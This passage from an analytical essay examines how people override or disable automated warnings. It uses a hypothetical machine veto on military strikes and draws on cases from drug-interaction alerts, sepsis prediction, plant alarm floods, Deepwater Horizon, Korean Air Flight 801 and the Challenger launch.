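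People may also be least receptive to automated advice when they most need it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants complied less with advice about avoiding collisions when the problems were harder. Some caution made sense because the automation's confidence was also lower on those problems, but the study suggests that they may have been overconfident in their own judgment too. Displaying the system's confidence made no difference to whether they complied.

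### High override rates and indiscriminate ones

An armed force could most easily record the share of objections that its commanders override, but that share alone is almost no help in judging whether the veto is working.

In the 10,000-strike example, 90 of the 585 objections are right and 495 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would override all 495 wrong objections, or 85 percent of the total. A reviewer who behaved like most of Bliss's students would uphold a random 15 percent, because about 15 percent are right, and so would also override 85 percent. Their override rates always match, because each equals the share of objections that are wrong. But the perfect reviewer stops 90 of the 100 bad strikes, while the second reviewer stops about 14.

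The same is true of less extreme cases. Suppose a reviewer overrides 95 percent of the wrong objections and 40 percent of the right ones. The reviewer then overrides 506 objections, or 87 percent of the total. Of the 79 objections the reviewer upholds, 54 are right, which prevents a little over half of the bad strikes. A reviewer who overrode 506 objections at random would also uphold 79, but only 12 of those would be right.

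The next table compares these reviewers with participants in two of the experiments. The rows for the experiments show the results if reviewers accepted right and wrong objections at the same rates as those participants.

| Reviewer | Right objections overridden | Wrong objections overridden | Overall override rate | Bad strikes stopped, of 100 | Sound strikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 85% | 90 | 0 |
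| Selective | 40% | 95% | 87% | 54 | 25 |
| Random | 87% | 87% | 87% | 12 | 67 |
| Students with false alarms in Dixon and colleagues | 7% | 65% | 56% | 84 | 173 |
| People in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | 52% | 66% | 64% | 43 | 168 |

The experimental rows probably overstate how many bad strikes people would stop. More than half of the alarms students heard in the study by Dixon and colleagues were true, and people may be less willing to uphold any alarm when 85 percent of them are false.

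Override selectivity is the rate at which people override wrong objections divided by the rate at which they override right ones. It is about 2.4 for the selective reviewer, who overrides 95% of wrong objections and 40% of right ones, and 1 for the random reviewer. It is about 9 for the students in Dixon and colleagues' study and 1.3 for the people an AI contradicted. The ratio can't rise far above 1 for someone who overrides nearly everything, so it is best to report both percentages with it.

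Selective overriding can also make a veto useful even when obeying it every time would produce fewer correct decisions than having no veto. With the selective reviewer, the force makes 9,929 correct decisions, compared with 9,900 without a veto, because it stops 54 bad strikes and blocks only 25 sound ones. With the random reviewer, it makes 9,845, fewer than if it ignored the veto altogether.

Measuring selectivity requires knowing which advice was right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) took the cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation and calculated separately how often people accepted correct advice and incorrect advice. Where a dataset had no first decisions, it estimated them from a control group that worked without AI. An armed force could easily record first decisions, since every vetoed order is one, but it would still need to establish which orders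 were bad.

If a staff stopped distinguishing correct objections from false ones, its overall override rate would barely change. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, the veto raises 509 objections per 10,000 strikes, of which about 9 are correct. If the staff went from overriding four of those nine to overriding all of them, its override rate would rise by about one percentage point.

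## Overridden alerts in medicine

Doctors override safety alerts every day, and reviewers can use hospital records to judge whether those overrides were justified. Prescribing alerts also appear after a professional has decided what to do, as a veto on a military strike would.

### How a prescribing alert works

A hospital doctor usually prescribes on a computer by choosing a drug, a dose and a schedule. Before the order goes through, the software checks it against the patient's record, using rules that the hospital often buys from an outside company. Some rules flag an unusual dose or a recorded allergy. Others flag drugs that interact with each other or are risky given the patient's age or kidney function.

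*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways the software can alert the doctor when an order matches a rule. A pop-up, or soft stop, halts the order until the doctor clicks a button or gives a reason for going on. A passive alert, or advisory flag, is only a line of text beside the order, which the doctor can ignore. Hospitals have also tried hard stops, which the doctor cannot override.

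Doctors can dismiss a pop-up alert in a few seconds. If the software asks for a reason, they commonly pick a stock phrase such as "Will monitor". The two-person override that Arkin and colleagues proposed for their ethical governor would take far more effort.

Many false alarms occur because the software applies its rules literally to the patient's record. If a patient once reacted to a pill that combines oxycodone and acetaminophen, the record may list an allergy to the combination, and the software then warns against plain acetaminophen. Doctors who replace one blood thinner with another may get a warning about giving both, because the software still lists the old one as active. Both rules are medically sound, but they don't apply to these patients.

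### How often doctors override

Clinicians usually override alerts about interacting drugs. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that physicians overrode 90 percent of these alerts (95 percent confidence interval: 85 to 95 percent). The rate was high even where hospitals had already cut the number of alerts significantly. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of about 80 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent.

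Neither average is a good guide to what will happen in a particular hospital. In the 2024 review, I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 100 percent. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). On three cardiology wards in England, observers shadowing prescribers saw them override 69 percent of 199 alerts of various kinds (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

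Doctors may also override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason for overriding was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27 percent). If the doctors did these things, more than half of the overrides followed the advice at least in part. A commander might similarly override an objection but send a drone to look at the target again before firing.

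The records can also overstate how often doctors heed alerts. Park and colleagues examined 382 alerts from the emergency department of a Seoul hospital, where the computer log showed that doctors had overridden 200 and heeded 182. But the charts showed that many doctors had withdrawn an order after an alert, then issued the same prescription again within 48 hours. After the researchers reclassified these cases as overrides, only 27 alerts still counted as heeded. A targeting staff could similarly withdraw a vetoed strike and resubmit it the next day, and a simple log would still record the veto as heeded.

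### Whether the overrides were right

Park and colleagues judged both the alerts and the doctors' responses, which most studies do not do. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the charts and found that only 28 of the 382 alerts were appropriate for the patient.

| | Overridden | Not overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alerts | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Inappropriate alerts | 340 | 14 | 354 |
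| Total | 355 | 27 | 382 |

Of the 355 overrides, 340 were of inappropriate alerts, so the doctors seem to have been right in 96 percent of their overrides. But so few alerts were appropriate that a doctor who overrode all 382 without reading them would have been right 93 percent of the time. The top row is more informative, because it shows that the doctors overrode 54 percent of the appropriate alerts. They overrode 96 percent of the inappropriate ones, which gives an override selectivity of about 1.8.

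In the earlier example, a strike veto flags 90 bad orders and 495 sound ones out of 10,000. If commanders responded as these doctors did, they would stop about 42 of the 100 bad strikes and block about 20 sound ones. Overriding at random at the same rate would stop only nine or ten bad strikes. But the commanders would still override the veto on more than half of the bad orders it flagged.

The study included only 28 appropriate alerts, so the share of such alerts that doctors override could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70 percent. The researchers also chose the alerts from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the 7 percent of alerts that were appropriate and the 93 percent override rate don't describe the whole department.

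Their definition may also make the doctors look better than they were. An alert counted as appropriate if it suited the patient's condition and had helped the doctor prescribe. An alert that a doctor ignored can hardly have helped, so the reviewers may have classified some good but ignored alerts as inappropriate. The reviewers also didn't always agree with each other, scoring 0.47 for agreement on the alerts and 0.28 on the responses, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

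Most other researchers have reviewed only the alerts that doctors overrode. The largest such project, by Nanji and colleagues, covered three years at one American hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary from a US government patient safety site, reports nearly 340,000 overrides. Clinicians overrode 73 percent of the alerts, and about 60 percent of those overrides were appropriate. Nearly all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about age or kidney function were not.

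These figures set a lower limit on the share of correct alerts that clinicians overrode, even though nobody judged the alerts they accepted. Out of every 100 alerts, clinicians overrode 73 and accepted 27. About 29 of the overrides were inappropriate, which suggests that those alerts were correct. If all 27 accepted alerts were also correct, clinicians overrode 29 of 56 correct alerts, or just over half. The share was higher if some of the accepted alerts were wrong. This estimate assumes that an override is inappropriate exactly when the alert is correct, which is only roughly true, since a doctor can sometimes reasonably override a correct alert and accept the risk.

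The hospital used an old system its own staff had built, and PSNet warns that the findings may not apply to commercial software. But the result is close to the one from Seoul, even though the American hospital's alerts were right far more often.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had removed many of the unimportant interaction alerts. Providers accepted 40 percent of the alerts. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often. Even in this group, 68 percent of the overrides were appropriate.

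Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3 percent to more than 90 percent. Some of that variation must come from how strict the reviewers were. It also comes from which alerts they chose, so a hospital that looked only at its allergy alerts could conclude that its doctors rarely override alerts inappropriately.

### A death after a dismissed warning

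Reviewers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston examined what happened to patients after clinicians overrode 2,448 alerts in six intensive care units in 2016 and 2017, and found that one of those patients died.

The patient had arrived with a dangerously long QT interval, the time the heart takes to reset electrically after each beat. Adjusted for heart rate, it was 535 milliseconds, and the reviewers treated anything above 500 as an injury in itself. The patient took the antiviral ritonavir at home, and the hospital was giving the antipsychotic quetiapine for agitation. When a clinician ordered the antidepressant trazodone, the software warned against combining it with ritonavir. The clinician overrode the warning. The patient then went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later.

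The reviewers classified the death as possibly related to the override. The patient was already critically ill, had an abnormal heart rhythm, and was on another new drug that could have made the rhythm worse, so nobody can say that heeding the alert would have prevented the arrest. The alert did warn of a real danger, but clinicians in these units were used to such warnings. Of the 2,448 overrides, 1,569 were of alerts about drug combinations that can lengthen the QT interval.

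Most overrides in these units had no such consequence. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of them, and 56 of those cases involved an injury. The drug definitely caused four of these injuries and might have caused the rest. Injuries were about six times as frequent after overrides that the reviewers considered inappropriate (16.5 per 100) as after appropriate ones (2.7 per 100). Even so, clinicians who wrongly dismissed an alert saw no injury about five times out of six, so they had little reason to think they had made a mistake.

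The overall benefit of the alerts is unclear. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026) describes a model-based American estimate that alerts on 279,476 prescriptions probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, 49 of them potentially serious, or about one for every 700 alerts. But *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review with searches to the end of 2024, describes the effect of interaction checking on patients as unproven. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes.

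### Alarms that watch the patient

Other hospital alarms respond to a patient's condition rather than an order. The most familiar are on bedside monitors, which sound when the heart rate or oxygen level appears to leave a safe range. A loose sensor or a patient turning over in bed can cause a false alarm. These alarms are less like a veto because they do not contradict a decision, but they too work only if staff respond to the rare true alarm among many false ones.

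Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has better-documented error rates. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. It updated every patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, their 2021 paper, reported that the model raised alerts in 18 percent of hospitalizations but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. These figures imply that only about 12 percent of the hospitalizations with alerts involved sepsis.

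Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. A strike veto could have the same weakness if a lawyer was about to reject most of the orders it correctly blocked.

Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 in the Michigan test. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's defining the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict what clinicians had already noticed. Developers who trained a veto on strikes that military lawyers had rejected would risk the same error, and the veto would be weakest on orders the lawyers had wrongly approved.

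In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version was clearly better, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the share of alerts that were false fell from between 86 and 93 percent to between 74 and 87 percent.

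One of the four, MetroHealth in Cleveland, comes close to the invented veto. The model's false-alarm rate there was about 4 percent, and its area under the curve was 0.92. But 1.8 percent of the visits in the test involved sepsis, so four out of five alerts were wrong. In Michigan the false-alarm rate was four times as high, but sepsis was more than twice as common, and 87 percent of alerts were wrong.

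These figures count each hospital visit once. Because the model keeps recalculating its score, one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues also counted each high score separately, and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 high scores to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the number substantially, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. A veto system that rechecked a target whenever new intelligence arrived could likewise produce many objections to the same target.

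The share of correct alerts also depends on what counts as sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version in nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians its scores. Under the definition most common in research, 2.9 percent of visits involved sepsis. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 percent of those cases, and 11.4 percent of its alerts were correct. Under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, only 1.2 percent of visits involved sepsis, and 6.8 percent of alerts were correct.

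By August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, hospitals in 95 organizations were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### Fatigue or good judgment

One common explanation for why doctors override so many alerts is that constant interruptions wear them down until they dismiss good alerts along with bad ones. Another is that they read the alerts and correctly reject them because most are wrong. Either would produce a high override rate, so the 90 percent average doesn't show which is right. As doctors see more alerts, their responses to correct ones should worsen if fatigue is the problem, but hold up if they are judging well.

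Researchers have rarely tested this, partly because few say what they mean by alert fatigue. In 2026, *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts, which may cause fatigue but doesn't measure it. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

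Override rates for different types of alert offer some evidence about whether doctors dismiss alerts by reflex. Ray and colleagues reason that if doctors are tired of alerts in general, they should override all types at similarly high rates. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians overrode about 97 percent of dose and kidney alerts but only 2 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. They must have distinguished between the types, although the alerts may also have differed in how they looked or how easily clinicians could follow their advice.

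Doctors can distinguish between types of alert and still judge them badly. In the hospital that Nanji and colleagues studied, clinicians were almost always right to override allergy alerts and usually wrong to override alerts about kidney function. Fatigue may have affected their response to some alerts more than others, or they may have underestimated the danger to the kidneys. Ray and colleagues point out that these problems need different remedies. If doctors misjudge a risk, cutting the number of alerts may do little good and could remove some that matter, while a clearer explanation of the danger might help.

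Changes over time are better evidence of fatigue. Pharmaceutical Press cites research on more than 611,000 allergy alerts at two American hospitals, where the override rate rose to about 88 percent over ten years. Doctors were more likely to override an alert they had seen before, and they overrode up to 74 percent of the alerts about serious reactions. These findings fit fatigue, but overriding a repeated alert would also make sense if the patient had taken the drug safely the first time. The doctors' main reason for overriding was that the alert was irrelevant, and if irrelevant alerts became more common over the decade, good judgment would also have raised the override rate.

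When Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own software with a commercial system in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians began to override some types more often. But the alerts also became less accurate, because the hospital lost rules it had spent years tailoring to its patients. Either change could explain the higher override rates.

*Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025) reviewed nine studies of how general practitioners view alerts and reminders. The doctors valued alerts as a safeguard, particularly when busy, but objected that there were too many and that some were inaccurate or not specific to the patient. They also lacked time in short consultations to deal with many of the alerts. Similarly, in the simulated chemical plant, students with an extra task checked fewer alarms.

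Doctors in Seoul and at Nanji and colleagues' hospital overrode about half or more of the correct alerts, which is the strongest evidence that good judgment can't be the whole explanation. That doesn't establish fatigue, because a doctor can misjudge a correct alert on the first day, and neither set of figures shows whether the same doctors responded better when the alerts were new.

Ray and colleagues propose a way to measure alert fatigue. Researchers would record how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts during an initial period, then look for a significant and lasting decline that other causes, such as a heavier workload, don't explain. The proposal is untested, but it matches what most people seem to mean by fatigue. For a machine veto, the important figure would be the share of correct objections that commanders uphold.

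An armed force would need data from many strikes to detect such a decline. Suppose commanders uphold 60 percent of correct objections at first and 40 percent later. Researchers would need about 97 correct objections from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop at the usual level of statistical confidence. The veto in the earlier example produces 90 correct objections per 10,000 strikes when 1 percent of orders are bad, so each period would have to cover about 10,800 strikes. If 0.1 percent of orders were bad, each period would have to cover about 108,000 strikes, roughly four times as many as the coalition carried out in its first three years against ISIS.

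## Alarm floods and disabled warnings in process plants and aviation

A prescribing alert usually concerns one patient and one drug. In a refinery or chemical plant, the sensors all measure parts of one connected process, so a single fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. Some plants also shut down automatically if conditions keep getting worse. A system that can veto military strikes could cause similar problems, since many vetoes may arrive at once and people may get tired of being stopped.

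### One fault, many alarms

A process alarm sounds when a measurement, such as the pressure in a vessel, crosses a set limit. In the simulated chemical plant described in *OperAItor* (2026), which is run by operators or AI agents, the alarm clears only when the measurement has fallen some way below the limit, so small fluctuations don't set it off repeatedly. An operator can acknowledge the alarm, but this changes nothing in the plant. If conditions worsen, an interlock (an automatic control that forces or blocks a particular action) may activate, and if that isn't enough, the plant stops. Designers set the alarm limits short of the interlock limits to give the operator some time to fix the problem first.

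Suppose the outlet valve of a vessel sticks shut. Liquid backs up and sets off a level alarm, then a pressure alarm. The equipment downstream runs short of liquid, which sets off low-flow alarms, and pumps may stop, which sets off more. All of these alarms may be correct, but the operator needs to find the stuck valve, which may have no alarm of its own.

A shut valve contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that the control system showed the valve as open. The screens gave the operators no overview of the process, and the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective. They tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms might have helped them realize this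 sooner, but HSE also blamed poor maintenance and a modification to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed.

In an alarm flood, an operator can miss the important alarm even if every alarm is true, because there isn't time to read them all. The cry-wolf effect doesn't explain this kind of failure. We therefore can't judge from a veto's positive predictive value whether people will cope with it, because that value doesn't depend on when the objections arrive.

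Objections to strikes could easily come in bursts, because many strikes rely on the same maps, databases and satellite images. At 1,000 strikes a day, the veto in the earlier example raises about one objection every 25 minutes. Suppose a staff orders 200 of those strikes in one hour, just after a software error has shifted the satellite images so that buildings no longer match their coordinates. The veto now objects to half of all sound orders. If 1 percent of the orders are bad, it will raise about 101 objections in that hour, and about two of them will be right. One lawyer spending ten minutes on each would need about 17 hours. The staff may well work out that the images are at fault and dismiss the whole batch, including the two valid objections along with the 99 false ones.

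A burst of objections could also be mostly correct. If a force went to war with an old list of enemy compounds, 30 of which had since become schools or clinics, a veto system with newer information might object to all 30 on the first night. Staff who had dismissed a batch of objections caused by bad images the day before might assume these had the same cause.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

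The usual alarm limits for process plants come from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The table gives the main limits for one operator's console, as summarized in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre.

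| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The target for the average alarm rate is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

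These limits are mostly rules of thumb. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that sat on the committees. The IChemE Safety Centre took its EEMUA figures from the guide's 2013 edition, and a newer edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced it.

The limit on the peak matters most in an emergency. A console that received 300 alarms in one ten-minute upset and none for the rest of a 30-day month would average 0.07 alarms per ten minutes and spend about 0.02 percent of the month in flood, easily meeting two of the three targets. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that operators hardly need alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. A force that tested a veto by counting its objections per day could make the same mistake, because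 the daily average is a poor measure of the busiest hour of a war's first night.

There seems to be no recent survey of how many process plants meet these limits. The best recent measurements come from ships, whose engine control rooms have similar alarm systems. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analyzed more than 40 million logged events from the engine rooms of 11 ships. None met the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, although two ferries met the target for the average alarm rate. The ships' highest ten-minute counts ranged from 21 on a tanker to 4,691 on a cruise ship.

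The researchers deliberately looked for ships with good safety records, so other ships may do worse. However, the limits assume that somebody is always in the control room, and many ships leave theirs unattended for hours. Alarms during those hours can't overload anyone in the control room, although they may wake the engineer on call.

A few faulty or badly set alarms caused much of the load. On one cruise ship, the spa pool's treatment plant alone raised about 97,000 alarms in 2023. A crew member told the researchers that operators sometimes took turns muting them. Crews also silenced many alarms without acknowledging them. On these systems, a silenced alarm does not sound again if the reading recovers and then crosses the limit a second time, so a crew member who silences an alarm to stop the noise may unintentionally disable the next warning.

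The same study recorded alarms on the bridge, where officers steer the ship. During a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, observers counted 163 alarms in 2 hours and 41 minutes, nearly all from the radar and the electronic charts. The officers later guessed that there had been 50 to 70. This suggests that they had forgotten or never noticed more than half of the alarms they were supposed to respond to. They had navigated mainly by looking out of the windows, which was probably safe in calm seas with good visibility.

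Recent audits in Norway suggest that some companies don't know whether they meet the limits. Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, found high alarm rates and many long-standing alarms at several drilling companies. In 2024 it audited the drilling contractors Odfjell Platform Drilling and Archer and found that neither had set internal requirements for its alarm systems. Havtil ordered both to do so by September 2025. The trade magazine Offshore reported that in 2026 Havtil criticized the energy company Equinor for inadequate monitoring of the alarms in a gas field's control room. These audits concern management more than alarm counts, so they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. But they found these problems in a closely regulated industry, many years after alarm limits were introduced.

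### Trips and bypasses

Because operators may miss or misread alarms, engineers also install trips, which shut down equipment automatically. A trip is a hard stop for the operator, and it works as well during an alarm flood as at other times because it doesn't need anyone's attention.

The engines of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had several layers of automatic shutdowns. An engine that sucks in flammable gas can run too fast and break apart. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), an electronic system would cut an engine's fuel and air at 13 percent above normal speed. If that failed, the engine's governor would cut the fuel at 15 percent, and a purely mechanical device would do so at 18 percent. On the night the rig exploded, crew members heard the engines speed up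 anyway. The engines sank with the rig, so investigators could not find out why the devices hadn't stopped them.

Trips also have false alarms, which are expensive because an unnecessary shutdown stops production and the crew then has to restart the equipment. Plant staff also sometimes have good reasons to bypass a trip for a while. For example, a technician who tests a pressure sensor on a running plant first has to make the shutdown system ignore that sensor, or the test may stop the plant.

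The danger is that nobody removes the bypass afterwards. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, therefore requires plants to record bypasses and limit how long they last. Control rooms have a similar arrangement for alarms, called shelving, which lets an operator silence a nuisance alarm until a control such as a timer brings it back.

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon kept one automatic shutdown continuously bypassed to avoid interruptions. It protected a control panel near the drill floor for the rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves that can seal the well. Air pressure inside the panel kept flammable gas away from its electrical parts. If the pressure dropped, for instance because someone opened the panel's doors, the shutdown would cut the power, and the crew would have to clear and restart the panel. A colleague told the chief electrician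 that the panel had been in bypass for five years, and that "the entire fleet runs them in ..."

The Coast Guard could not establish what ignited the gas, so the bypass may have made no difference. But the case still suggests a risk of hard stops. The panel offered no way to keep the power on briefly while someone dealt with a harmless interruption, so the crew had to either accept every shutdown or disable them all, and they chose to disable them. Commanders who cannot override an individual veto might similarly press for someone to switch off the whole veto system.

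### The Deepwater Horizon's inhibited alarms

On the evening of April 20, 2010, gas and drilling mud burst out of the well beneath the rig. The explosions and fire killed 11 of the 126 people on board, and the well leaked oil for 87 days.

The rig had gas and fire detectors that sounded an alarm at three control stations. The general alarm, which would warn the whole crew, did not start automatically, so someone at one of the stations had to sound it. The chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the crew routinely set some detectors to an "inhibited" mode, in which the control panel would show the gas but no alarm would sound. In the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams said he was told that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He said he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the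 explosion.

Transocean, which owned the rig, denied that this was an oversight or a convenience. In a statement quoted by Fox News, it said the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms were in good condition and "not bypassed". It also said that a person on the bridge sounded the general alarm only when conditions required it, and that too many false alarms can be a safety risk.

The Coast Guard's description of the system supports part of Transocean's account, confirming that a person had to sound the general alarm. There is a reasonable case for that design, because if every faulty detector woke 126 people, some of them might soon stay in bed. Lost sleep is a real concern. On three of the five ships with unattended engine rooms in Schliemann-Haug and colleagues' study, an engine alarm sounded on more than four nights in five. But the Coast Guard also found that some gas detectors were bypassed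 or not working at the time of the explosions. Seven months earlier, an audit for BP had found two broken gas detectors, seven broken fire detectors, and an alarm panel near the drill floor with so many active faults that the system did not work there, which the driller and assistant driller on duty had not known.

The design also depended on the person on the bridge knowing what to do. The officer on watch that night knew that several gas alarms had sounded there, and the drill floor had called to report trouble with the well. When the engine control room called to ask what was going on, the officer did not mention the gas or advise the engineers to shut down the engines. Nobody had given the officer training or a procedure for that. The crew also failed to sound the general alarm after two detectors went off, although the rig's procedures required it.

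The Coast Guard thought that shutting down the engines immediately might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. But the rig used its engines to stay in position, and drifting could have damaged its connection to the well. It is hard to weigh those risks in a few minutes without a plan made in advance.

Inhibiting the detectors may not have caused any deaths, because the people on the bridge had enough alarms to know there was gas and still did not shut down the engines. The clearer lesson is that the rig's managers had weakened the warnings in advance to deal with a nuisance, and had made someone they hadn't prepared responsible for most of what remained.

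### The altitude warning at Guam

Korean Air Flight 801 from Seoul was approaching Guam early on August 6, 1997, when it flew into high ground about three miles from the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The airport's glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468* (2000) attributes the crash mainly to the crew. The captain did not properly brief or fly the approach, and the first officer and flight engineer did not effectively check the captain's flying. The captain was also tired, and the airline's training was inadequate.

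The NTSB also listed as a contributing factor that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had intentionally inhibited the minimum safe altitude warning system it ran at Guam. The system compares an aircraft's altitude with the height of the terrain and, if the aircraft is too low, alerts the air traffic controller, who can then warn the crew by radio. FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, the agency's own account of the accident, gives the reason as "reliability concerns", which presumably refers to nuisance alerts.

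Friedman-Berg and colleagues later estimated that 91 percent of warnings of this type at en-route facilities were nuisances. If the same share had applied at Guam, the FAA would have removed about ten useless warnings for every useful one.

The controllers whom Wickens and colleagues studied coped well with false conflict alerts, so those at Guam might have tolerated the nuisance alerts and still acted on a real one. But conflict alerts warn of other aircraft rather than terrain, and fewer of them were false, so the finding may not apply to Guam.

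A warning might not have saved the flight. It could not have pulled the aircraft up by itself, as the collision-avoidance system on some fighter jets can. The controller would have had to notice it and reach the crew, and the crew would have had to climb in time. But because the system was inhibited, nobody on duty that night received a warning.

### Switching off a veto

Hospital staff usually override nuisance alerts one at a time. A doctor who overrides an alert has had the chance to read it, and the doctors in Seoul still heeded almost half of the appropriate ones. But once an organization disables a warning, nobody responds to the true alarms it would have given.

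Suppose a force fighting in a city disables the veto's rule against targets near schools because it triggers constantly. In the example of 10,000 strikes, the veto raised 495 wrong objections and 90 right ones. If the school rule accounted for 295 of the wrong objections and 30 of the right ones, disabling it would leave 260 objections, 60 of them right.

The veto now catches 60 of the 100 bad orders instead of 90. But the share of its objections that are right has risen from 15 to 23 percent, and commanders will probably override a smaller share of its objections, so anyone who judges the veto by these two figures will conclude that it has improved.

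Leaving the rule on would have been worthwhile even if the staff overrode most of its objections. The selective reviewer described earlier overrides 40 percent of correct objections, so it would have stopped 18 of the 30 bad strikes that the rule caught. Reviewing all 325 of the rule's objections at ten minutes each would take about 54 hours, or three hours of a lawyer's time for each bad strike prevented. The reviewer would also have wrongly blocked about 15 sound strikes. Most forces that care about the law would presumably accept that tradeoff if they saw it written down. But the staff would notice the time spent on every review, and they couldn't tell the 18 bad strikes from any others until somebody investigated them.

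People who disable a warning may also have no reason to regret it for a long time. If a gas detector has a 5 percent chance of being needed in any given year, a crew that silences it has about a 77 percent chance of going five years without needing it. By then, most of the crew may never have heard it sound, and a newcomer who asks about it will learn that the whole fleet silences its detectors too.

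## How overriding becomes routine

An officer who dismisses the machine's objections out of fatigue might consider them more carefully after a week's leave. But if the whole staff dismisses them, the officer will return to colleagues who override everything, and a newcomer who has never seen a false alarm will join the same group. Overriding is then the group's normal practice, and it can continue even if nobody is tired. The best-known account of how groups develop such practices comes from the American space shuttle program.

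### Challenger and Columbia

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The cause was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the booster rockets. Hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against lifting off below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

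The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch because it looked like a typical case of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for launch decisions and had consistently followed it. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, popularized the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal.

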